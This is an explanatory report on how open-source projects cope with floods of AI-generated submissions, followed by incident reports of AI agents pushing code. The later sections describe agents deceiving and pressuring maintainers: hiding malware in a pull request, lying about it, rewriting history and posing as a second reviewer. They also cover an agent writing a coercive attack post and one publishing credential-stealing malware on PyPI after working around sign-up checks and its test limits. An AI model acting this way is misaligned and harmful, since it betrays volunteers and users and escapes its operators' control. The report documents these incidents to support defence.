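Dispute rates would also leave out unwanted purchases that shoppers don't notice or don't think worth contesting. OpenAI and Meta could estimate how many of these purchases users approve by occasionally showing consenting users an order with a planted mistake, such as the wrong size or a late delivery date, and canceling it before any money moves. The share of planted mistakes that users approve would give a miss rate for real shoppers, much as Anthropic's planted commands did for its testers.

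## Case reports of open-source projects with too many submissions

Unlike payment firms, some open-source maintainers describe almost week by week how their checks are going. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the data transfer program curl, gives the longest account. Curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so its maintainers deal with reports of security flaws before any other work.

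### Curl's reward program

According to Stenberg (2026) in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl started paying for valid reports in April 2019. It ran the program with HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software projects. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, and Stenberg had until then considered the program a success (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

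Only about 5% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were genuine. Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 that one report in six used to be real, but now only one in 20 or 30 was (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team worked on each report, and each of them spent 30 minutes to three hours on it. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent a combined 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw. Some members may have had only three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could take up all of that time.

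The false reports could look convincing. In May 2025 somebody described an attack on curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and included output from a debugging tool as proof. The function named in the report did not exist, and the output was invented. Stenberg admitted he had spent far too much time on it.

That month, in a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw must say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent AI-generated junk. Brockmeier writes that the question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a report fails, but that hardly matters to someone with a new account. Publicly shaming the worst reporters helped a little.

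Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, similar to the deposit in the submission-cost model. It would probably have slowed the reports, but it seemed hostile for a project that wants anyone to be able to report a problem, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

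### From false reports to real flaws

Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). By then the problem was the number of reports rather than their accuracy. False reports had practically disappeared by April, and the share that revealed a real vulnerability had recovered to about 15%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May curl was getting more than one a day, most of them detailed and of high quality, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Eighteen came within 24 hours that month, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg's email *Daniel's week*, May 18, 2026).

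A report of a real flaw makes more work than a false one, because once the team has confirmed the flaw, it must write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a detailed warning. Stenberg was spending almost every day on this work, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

Stenberg gives AI tools a lot of credit for these discoveries. In May 2025 he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) writes that the first came that August from Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google. The next month, researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. About 50 led to fixes, and many of the others were real but too minor to fix.

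Even the best tools still report lesser problems as vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last report recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described. Curl had asked for the scan, but Stenberg is considering leaving the program if the findings remain so trivial.

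Yet the same scanner had helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Curl would have turned away the researcher's report if it had refused all reports made with AI. Under rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Curl brought its next release forward to October 14 to fix this flaw and 21 lesser ones (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

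By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about one every four days and as many as it had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. To cope, the maintainers now demand stronger evidence of harm before they call a bug a vulnerability. Since October 26 they have also asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Public reporting gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, a risk that Stenberg accepts only for flaws of low or medium severity.

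The false reports may have stopped for reasons other than the end of rewards. Four days after payments stopped, Stenberg said the early data suggested little difference. Curl also moved its reports to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March, and AI models were improving quickly. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Curl's decision can't explain the trend in those projects, so better models probably account for much of the change. Still, the lack of a reward may have deterred people hoping for easy money.

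### Godot's doubts about newcomers

At Godot, a free engine for making video games, much of the strain comes from not knowing who or what wrote the code. Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers, said in February 2026 that maintainers had to second-guess every pull request from a new contributor, several times a day, according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. They wonder whether the author understands the code, whether the test results are made up and whether an error came from an AI or an inexperienced person, according to a repost of Verschelde's Bluesky thread. When they ask about AI, they are often told that the author used it only to write the description because their English is poor, which may often be true but which maintainers can't check.

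Whether a person will learn from the feedback affects how much time a reviewer should spend on a patch. Correcting a beginner's patch can take longer than writing the code oneself, but the beginner may learn from it and become a maintainer. Godot (2026) explains in its new contribution policy that giving up free time is much harder to justify when the feedback goes to a machine.

The policy, announced on June 30, bans autonomous AI agents and any substantial use of AI to write code. Contributors must disclose smaller uses. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before submitting a new feature or a major restructuring, but can fix bugs and improve documentation without it. Newcomers can therefore earn trust through small tasks that are quick to check.

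Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reports that contributors disclosed AI use in only 1.27% of the pull requests merged in recent release cycles. The figure doesn't count rejected pull requests or undisclosed AI use, so it doesn't show that AI added little to reviewers' workload.

### Why tldraw closed its doors

The company behind tldraw, a drawing tool for websites, decided in January 2026 to close all outside pull requests automatically. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, does not object to AI-written code and expects the company's own developers to use AI. Ruiz (2026) writes in *Stay away from my trash!* that the outside pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and that the team had begun merging some. But contributors often ignored the project's existing patterns or abandoned a change without signing the required legal agreement. Some had sent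 dozens of pull requests to dozens of projects.

Ruiz had accidentally made the problem worse by using an AI command that turned hasty notes, such as a complaint about a menu, into professional-looking bug reports. When a note was too vague, the AI sometimes invented a bug or proposed a useless solution. Outsiders' agents then wrote code to fix problems that didn't exist. Ruiz would have read a report like this first and noticed that it made no sense, but the outsiders didn't know enough to do that. Before AI, few people would have put so much work into answering such a poor report.

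Ruiz concludes from this that outside code may no longer be worth having. If an agent can write the code once somebody has understood the problem, the maintainers may as well run the agent themselves. They still want outsiders to report bugs and discuss designs. Ruiz's own experience partly supports this. Years earlier, the maintainers of Excalidraw, a drawing tool, closed his first pull request for new arrowheads and asked him to discuss the idea first. Working out how users would choose an arrowhead took several rounds, and writing the final code was the easy part. But Excalidraw's maintainers eventually merged his work, and he might have been less willing to do that research for a project that would never accept his code.

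### How much of the load comes from AI

AI doesn't cause all of these difficulties. In July 2025 Stenberg recognized about 20% of curl's reports as AI junk, and about 5% were genuine. The remaining 75% were neither, though he suspected that AI had produced some of them. By February 2026, in his slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), he estimated that 30% to 70% of reports were AI junk and said the exact rate was hard to assess. Godot acknowledges that it had too few reviewers before AI arrived and had "successfully ignored" the shortage.

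Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and were merging more than 90 million a month by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These totals show that programmers are producing more, but they exclude rejected pull requests, so they don't measure how much poor work maintainers had to turn away.

We also can't tell how common overload is, because maintainers with a manageable queue have little reason to write about it. The broadest estimate comes from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three security reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but some projects now get hundreds at once. At his estimate of two to eight hours per report, 200 reports would take one person 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work. He didn't say how many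 projects have received that many reports, and Axios found that the increase was mainly affecting the most popular ones.

These accounts are more useful for seeing how overload spreads through a project. Curl's July pause is the clearest example, because security reports stopped while most other work could continue. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to waiting pull requests and neglected parts of the code, so the reports had evidently been taking time away from other work. Some of the relief may have come from having a summer holiday.

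### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence so far | Sound contributions it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | Reviewers know where to look harder | At curl, people soon stopped admitting it | Good AI-assisted work from people who answer honestly |
| Bans | Repeat offenders leave | New accounts got round curl's bans | Work by beginners whose mistakes look like an AI's |
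| Ending rewards | Weak reports no longer pay | Junk vanished at curl, but AI also improved | Reports from specialists who need the income |
| Capping open pull requests | Each outsider must choose their best work | Praise from a few maintainers | Work by productive outsiders stuck behind slow reviews |
| Closing to outsiders | The queue disappears | tldraw kept its policy after five months | Fixes from expert users; future maintainers |
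| Vouching for newcomers | A trusted person screens them first | Still experimental | Work by able people who know nobody in the project |
| AI sorting | Agents test and group submissions before people look | Two projects report much smaller backlogs or faster closing | Valid reports that an agent wrongly dismisses |
| A temporary pause | Maintainers recover | Worked well at curl for one month | Urgent reports, which have to wait |
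| Paid maintainers | More hours for review | Little direct evidence | None |

Disclosure and bans were the least effective measures at curl because both depend on the honesty of the people they target. A dishonest submitter can lie about using AI, or return under a new account after a ban. Godot's disclosure rule will probably have the same weakness, although a false answer could give maintainers a clear reason for a ban.

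Curl still gets enough good security reports after it stopped paying rewards for them, but it may be unusual. Aisle, a security company, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and finding flaws in such famous software is good publicity. Specialists may be less willing to examine an obscure library without pay. Projects that never paid for reports can't reduce submissions by ending rewards. At Stenberg's talk, someone from one such project said its security reports had increased by 600%.

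### Caps, closures and vouching

GitHub has given maintainers several new ways to limit submissions. Since February 2026, they have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from named collaborators (GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026)). GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a milder setting that caps how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Pull requests opened by a user's AI agent count towards the cap, drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organizations apply one cap to all their projects (GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026)).

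The cap counts undecided pull requests, so unlike arXiv's monthly limit, it becomes stricter when reviewers are slow. With a cap of two, an outsider who waits a week for each decision can send about 104 pull requests a year, but one who waits three months can send only eight. The most overloaded projects will therefore hold back good contributors the most. If a maintainer instead closes each bad pull request within an hour, the cap is too loose, because an agent can send 48 a day.

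An AutoGPT maintainer told GitHub that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose which maintainers to quote, and it gives no figures for reviewing time or for good work lost. It also concedes that a cap in one project does not stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others. In August the mapping project GRASS GIS was trying a cap that exempted nobody. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, reasoned that this would also limit an attacker who took over a regular contributor's account.

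If a project refuses code but accepts bug reports, as tldraw does, submitters may have their agents write bug reports instead. GitHub has begun extending its limits on pull requests to bug reports, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026).

More projects are restricting pull requests from outsiders. The web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026). The note-taking app Joplin now closes newcomers' pull requests without review. In the discussion under Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue. Another person said that even unfinished pull requests can be useful because users can copy the code into their own versions, a benefit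 that merge rates don't measure.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a system called Vouch that lets newcomers take part in a project only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. GitHub describes it as a promising experiment but acknowledges that restrictions can most hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith. Vouching also checks the person rather than the code, so a patient attacker could win a maintainer's trust and then submit harmful code. Hashimoto now expects large projects to stop accepting contributions completely, according to the technology publication Latent Space.

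### AI sorting and paid time

Some projects have agents deal with the queue before a person sees it. The software company Vercel had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. It set up separate agents to reproduce each bug, write a fix and review the fix. Vercel said that four weeks later the system was writing 25% to 35% of merged changes and closing 70% to 80% of issues. At Astro, a tool for building websites, an agent also asks whoever reported a bug to confirm that the proposed fix works. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, told Latent Space that for five years problems had come in faster than the team could handle them, and that this had changed within six months.

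Asking the person who reported the bug is a good safeguard, since they can test the fix on the problem they had. But a closed issue may still be unsolved, and neither project reports what share of its agents' closures were wrong. A project could estimate this by having a maintainer reread a random sample of what its agents had closed. Stenberg's slides list AI analyzers that dismiss valid security reports among the technology's harms. Schott also worries about who would take over if the few remaining maintainers went on holiday, since projects have usually found new maintainers through reviewing outsiders' code.

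A pause requires no money or software, and Stenberg calls curl's pause one of the project's best decisions in a long while. But it delays good reports along with bad ones. Curl received the report of its serious September flaw on the 15th and confirmed it within hours. If the same report had arrived on July 1, nobody would have looked at it until August 3.

Paying maintainers is the only remedy in the table that turns nobody away. Verschelde called it the only viable solution he could think of, and Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to fund more developers. If reports still take as long to check as they did in 2025, checking seven a week takes about 10 to 84 hours. One more full-time maintainer, after getting to know the code, could do nearly half of that work or more. Funding is hard to find, though. In July curl kept serving customers with paid support contracts but refused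 reports from everyone else. This gave companies that use curl a good reason to sign up, but none did.

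## Incident reports of agents seeking to have code merged

Maintainers, even overloaded ones, can usually expect a submitter to accept a refusal or lose interest, but in two incidents in 2026 an agent argued with people who objected to its code. In one, the maintainer of myNetwork, a small network scanning program, refused the agent's change, which contained hidden malware. In the other, a maintainer of Anaconda, the installer for the Fedora operating system, merged the agent's incorrect fix.

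| Stage | myNetwork | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's activity | Between July 25 and 28 | From April 7, regularly from May 12 |
| Objection | A student warns in public that the code is malicious | A maintainer questions the fix |
| Agent's response | Denies it, revises the code and adds support from a second account | Posts further justifications |
| Decision | The maintainer refuses the change | The maintainer merges it |
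| Release | None | Two related changes go out on May 26 |
| Discovery of the agent | AISI's network monitoring, July 28 | Fedora developers, late May |
| Cleanup | GitHub suspends the false accounts | The Anaconda team reverts the changes; new version on June 2 |

### A student's warning at myNetwork

AISI was testing how well models could break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for such exercises. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers for cybersecurity work. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and it hadn't told the agents not to deceive people.

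SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that AISI gave agents on the harder of two ranges the instructions for the easier one, which led some to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. But AISI found that this didn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some with the right instructions went outside the limits too.

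One Mythos 5 agent attacked myNetwork by mistake. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a project with a matching name. That project led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulated network would automatically install this developer's software. Neither developer was connected to the test.

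The agent's pull request fixed a real bug, but it also contained hidden code that would download malware. The code was designed to stay inactive during automated checks, so passing them would not have shown that the change was safe. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have infected other developers working on myNetwork and, after a release, anyone who installed the program.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware. He was looking for open-source projects to improve his resume, according to Reuters (2026). He posted a warning on the pull request. The agent replied that the change was harmless, claimed that the suspicious code was left over from private testing, and rewrote its branch's history to remove the evidence. Over about 34 hours of work, it submitted three versions of the hidden code, replacing each one after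 somebody objected.

The agent then used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork and had supposedly reviewed the change. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes, the agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after the reply from its first account so that the two would look independent. The first account publicly thanked the second for its "independent verification".

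Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help examine it, and this confirmed his suspicion. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent briefly gained control inside that environment during the test, but it found no passwords or keys and couldn't get out. Socket places this test before Demir's public warning, while SC Media places it after he began to doubt himself. The maintainer then refused the change "for security reasons".

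In its August account, AISI gives much of the credit to the maintainer, but the later reports make clear that Demir raised the alarm. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have found the malware without him. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI discovered the attack separately on July 28, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Demir had assumed he was arguing with a person "because it was clearly lying to me," and learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him.

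### Attempts in simulation

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits on the real internet in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of those nine runs didn't involve a malicious pull request, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would send one.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar attacks in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent a hacking challenge and notes on its earlier failures. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

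Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected more often that their behavior was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Every scenario began with a difficult hacking task, so agents doing ordinary programming would probably attack far less often than the worse figures suggest.

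When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open a GitHub account. In the real incident, GitHub's test for automated sign-ups blocked the agent's first attempts to register, but the agent later found a connection where no test appeared. A more consistent sign-up check might have stopped the attack before it reached a volunteer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the incident in simulation and added evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked every time, though when asked directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. A maintainer may therefore not be able to stop such an agent by explaining that the project is real. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack to the agent's notes reduced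 the attacks to three in 25 runs, but only the operator can do that.

### A merged fix at Fedora

The agent in the Fedora case used an established contributor's account. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, traced the first suspicious change to April 7, when the account altered the priority of a bug report for no obvious reason. From May 12 it regularly assigned bugs to itself, although its owner didn't maintain the affected software. It closed some reports with comments that just repeated what the bug's reporter had written. Two GitHub accounts linked to the account also sent patches to five projects, including an image viewer, an audio tool and Anaconda, according to AI Beat (2026).

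One of the Anaconda patches was presented as a fix for a boot failure, but it was wrong. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with more AI-written justifications. According to Williamson, as reported in Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, these eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the patch. A member of the Anaconda team, however, described the replies as somewhat odd but plausible, and said they addressed the team's questions. The maintainer may therefore have been persuaded, worn down or both.

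Yanko Kaneti, another Fedora developer, was the first to notice something wrong, when he saw strange changes in Fedora's bug tracker rather than a fault in the code. Williamson then went through the account's history and wrote to its owner on May 27, copying in Fedora's developers. The Anaconda team reverted the incorrect fix, but two related changes had already shipped in Anaconda 45.5. According to The Context (2026), version 45.5 was released on May 26, and version 45.6, which removed the changes, on June 2.

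The account's owner told Williamson that somebody had stolen the login details and that the agent belonged to someone else. Williamson wasn't sure, because the GitHub account that the owner now gave as genuine was an hour old and the owner's emails didn't read like earlier ones. He said he didn't know whether the owner was telling the truth, the owner had been running the agent, or a thief still controlled the email address. Fedora withdrew the account's privileges, but the motive was still unknown when Brockmeier's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) appeared in June.

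Williamson reported that nothing he had found so far looked outright malicious, though he had checked only the account's bug tracker activity and the linked pull requests. The incorrect fix was still a false accept. If the agent's operator only wanted to help, the case shows that an agent can get bad code through review without any plan to cause harm.

Fedora already had a policy on AI-assisted work. It holds the human contributor fully accountable and requires transparency about the use of AI tools, according to It's FOSS. Such a policy can make an honest contributor more careful. But if the login details really were stolen, the person it held accountable didn't know about the patches.

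### An attack on the person who refused

A submitter can also pressure a maintainer after the decision. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed an AI agent's pull request that proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task marked as suitable for newcomers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act with little supervision. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

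Anthropic (2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The harm came from the agent's response to the refusal. Unlike in the myNetwork case, nobody reported that the code itself was dangerous.

The affair then led to a failure to check AI output before publication. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations he had never written. His site blocks AI agents, so he guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations and it invented them when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Its editors had apparently not compared them with Shambaugh's public post.

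Refusing a change can therefore expose a maintainer to a public attack, in addition to taking up the time spent reading it. Suppose a borderline patch would do a project slightly more harm than good. Refusing it would benefit the whole project, but only the maintainer would risk being attacked. A volunteer who has seen what happened to Shambaugh might reasonably merge the patch to avoid a fight. The project's records would then show an ordinary merge, with no sign of why the maintainer agreed to it.

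### The xz backdoor

People used similar pressure before AI agents could. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been sending the project useful changes for more than two years. During that time, the maintainer, Lasse Collin, received complaints about slow progress and calls to share control from other accounts that now appear to have been fake. Collin, who was unpaid and had said that his capacity was limited, eventually let Jia Tan publish releases, two of which contained the backdoor.

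Development versions of Fedora and Debian already included the backdoored code when Freund found it. He found it while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, not while reviewing xz. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The member of the Anaconda team thought the preparation for an attack like this could look very similar to what the agent had done. A new contributor would make harmless changes, answer questions politely and gain trust before adding anything dangerous. The maintainers couldn't have told from the Fedora agent's early pull requests whether it was preparing an attack.

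AI agents could make this kind of preparation take much less effort. An agent using the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of creating its GitHub account, according to Plushcap's summary of a report by the security company Socket. Maintainers of several major projects merged its work. The agent didn't disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, and it cited its merged changes when it emailed maintainers to offer paid services. It appears to have been looking for customers, but an attacker could use the same kind of record to seem trustworthy.

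### Why one change was refused and the other merged

The myNetwork and Anaconda cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference decided the outcome. An incorrect fix is also harder to recognize than code that downloads malware, because people may honestly disagree about whether the fix works. Still, the details suggest what may help a maintainer under pressure.

At myNetwork a second reader, Demir, spoke up before the maintainer decided. Fedora's careful second readers, Kaneti and Williamson, became involved only after the merge. Until then, the maintainer who had objected to the fix also had to answer the agent's replies and decide whether to merge it. Someone who hasn't taken part in a long argument can start with the code instead of the submitter's explanations, so a project with several maintainers could ask an uninvolved colleague to decide whenever a submitter disputes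 an objection. Many small projects have only one maintainer and can't do this. myNetwork was also lucky that Demir happened to be looking for projects to work on that week.

The agent at myNetwork tried to supply its own second reviewer, the Lena Brandt account. That account had no authority to approve the change, so it could only influence what the maintainer and Demir believed. Maintainers should therefore give little weight to praise from an account they don't know, however detailed its review. They should pay more attention to a specific warning from a stranger, because they can check it. They lose some time if the warning is false, but false praise may lead them to merge malware.

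Running the code gave Demir evidence that the agent couldn't argue away. This was safe because his test environment was isolated and contained no useful passwords. If he had run the code on his ordinary computer, it might have compromised that computer. The equivalent test for the Anaconda patch would have been to reproduce the boot failure and check whether the patch fixed it in the situations that worried the maintainer. That test can take longer than reading a reply, but the maintainer needs to run it only once for each version of the patch.

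Demir told Claude what he suspected, which probably made the fault easier to find, as in the review experiments where people or models looked specifically for security faults. Another Claude model had written the malware, and Claude models can share blind spots. But shared blind spots matter most when an author has made a mistake without knowing it, and this author had hidden the fault on purpose.

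The submitter's standing may also have mattered. The account that sent the malware to myNetwork was new, while the Fedora account had a legitimate history. According to The Context, Brockmeier concludes that an agent with such a history has a good chance of getting busy maintainers to accept questionable code. But the member of the Anaconda team said the submitter had at first looked like an eager new contributor, so the team may have been generous because it hoped to gain a colleague rather than because of existing trust. A rule that applied extra checks only to newcomers would have covered this submitter at Anaconda, but it wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who was a maintainer by the time the backdoor appeared.

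Agents also have an advantage in any argument where persistence helps. Suppose a tired maintainer has a 10% chance of giving in after each reply. After ten replies, there is about a 65% chance that they have merged the change, even if none of the replies contains a good argument. The agent can write all ten in a few minutes. A maintainer could limit this by asking for specific evidence, such as a test that fails without the change and passes with it, and closing the pull request if the next reply doesn't include it. This would sometimes turn away newcomers who have a sound fix but don't know how to write the test.

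A submitter that persists can also expose itself. The agent at myNetwork claimed both that its change downloaded nothing and that the suspicious code had been left there by accident. An honest contributor might make one of those claims but would be unlikely to make both. The agent's revisions removed the earlier code from view, which made the inconsistency harder to notice. A maintainer who saves a copy of the first version, or reads the one that GitHub's notifications point to, can more easily compare the submitter's claims with what the code did.

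All of this pressure fell on individuals. Demir faced two accounts that agreed with each other, one Anaconda maintainer had to answer the agent's replies, and the matplotlib agent attacked Shambaugh by name. Large projects could announce contested refusals in the name of the whole team, so that no single volunteer becomes the target. This might have protected Shambaugh, but nobody has tested it, and an agent could still look up who closed the pull request. Such measures help only where a person has to approve something, and the agent would not have needed anyone's approval to upload its own package to PyPI.

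### Merges that nobody noticed

These cases are public only because somebody noticed the agent, so they can't show how many harmful changes maintainers merge. Suppose agents send harmful changes to 100 projects, and maintainers refuse 40 and merge 60. If five of the refusals become public and somebody later discovers one of the merges, maintainers would appear to have caught five of the six known harmful changes, or 83%, when they actually caught 40% of the total.

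The record could also be biased the other way. Maintainers close many bad pull requests in seconds and never mention them, whereas a bad merge at a well-known project attracts attention. We don't know how large either bias is, so even a large count of incidents can't give a catch rate.

The Fedora agent might have escaped notice if it had sent only patches. Kaneti became suspicious because of its clumsy changes in the bug tracker, and without them nobody would have had an obvious reason to reread code that the Anaconda team had already accepted. At myNetwork, the attack would probably have become public even if the maintainer had merged the change, because AISI was running the agent and had records of what it did. A private operator might not monitor its agent, or might not want to tell anyone what it did.

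An operator with full records can still overlook an incident. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July 2026 disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth case in them, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also searched about 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behavior.

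Maintainers can't search an agent's transcripts, but they can reread what they have merged. Williamson did this for one account after he had reason to suspect it. To estimate how many harmful changes they miss, several projects could each year have someone who wasn't involved in the original review reread a random sample of merged changes from outside contributors. If one in 1,000 of these changes is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, so the projects would need to pool large samples. Even then, the second reviewer might also miss a well-hidden backdoor.

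## Incident reports where acceptance was automatic or absent

A Mythos 5 agent published malware on PyPI without having to persuade anyone, because nobody has to read an upload there before other people can install it. A week later, another Mythos 5 agent argued with people who objected to its code at myNetwork.

### The mlflow-ui package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that was told to break into a fictional company as part of a hacking exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The agent found a document telling the company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it.

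Opening an account proved much harder than uploading the malware. The agent needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It failed to find a way to pay for a number, including with cryptocurrency, but then found a free provider of disposable email addresses that PyPI hadn't blocked. In its later assessment, Anthropic estimates that the agent decided to upload malware at around its 70th action and uploaded it at around its 1,400th. The sign-up requirements took up much of a long session but didn't stop the agent. PyPI now rejects addresses it identifies as disposable, which might have closed this route.

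OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of malware and software flaws, describes mlflow-ui, a package that posed as part of the widely used machine learning tool MLflow. The package ran as soon as someone installed it. It collected the computer's settings, including any passwords and access keys stored there, and sent them to an outside address. Then it downloaded a second program that searched for databases to copy.

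Anthropic says the package was online for roughly an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public log and reports in *Edition 14* that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Anthropic may have counted the time until deletion, or rounded up. Either way, 15 systems ran the package before it disappeared.

Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with removing mlflow-ui, but an outsider probably triggered them. According to PyPI's incident report of April 2026, reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. The contributor kam193 listed the package in OSV about 16 minutes after its upload, shortly before the quarantine. The Austrian newspaper Heute, in *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), credits a security expert in Vienna with finding the malware and warning about it.

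### How fast is fast enough?

Eighteen minutes is quick for PyPI, which received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025).

The harm also depends on how often the package is installed. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen key to publish malware in new versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI models. PyPI quarantined those versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, and by then people and machines had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. At that rate, even 18 minutes would have meant about 14,000 downloads. Hakan found only 19 downloads of mlflow-ui through pip, Python's standard installer, on the day of the upload, and hardly anyone had a reason to look for it.

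More than half of LiteLLM's exposure period passed before anyone reported a problem, so a faster response from administrators could have prevented less than half of it. Automatic quarantine also depends on reports. In a similar attack on another package, telnyx, it took effect 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

Removing one bad version may also leave the attacker free to publish another. On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked it after about 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded a second version, which PyPI blocked after another eight minutes, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*. To prevent this, a registry has to suspend the right to publish as well as block the bad file.

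Users can add their own acceptance point. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore versions published in, say, the last three days. A three-day wait would have kept users from installing any of the malicious versions described here. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that looks for such fixes and lets them through.

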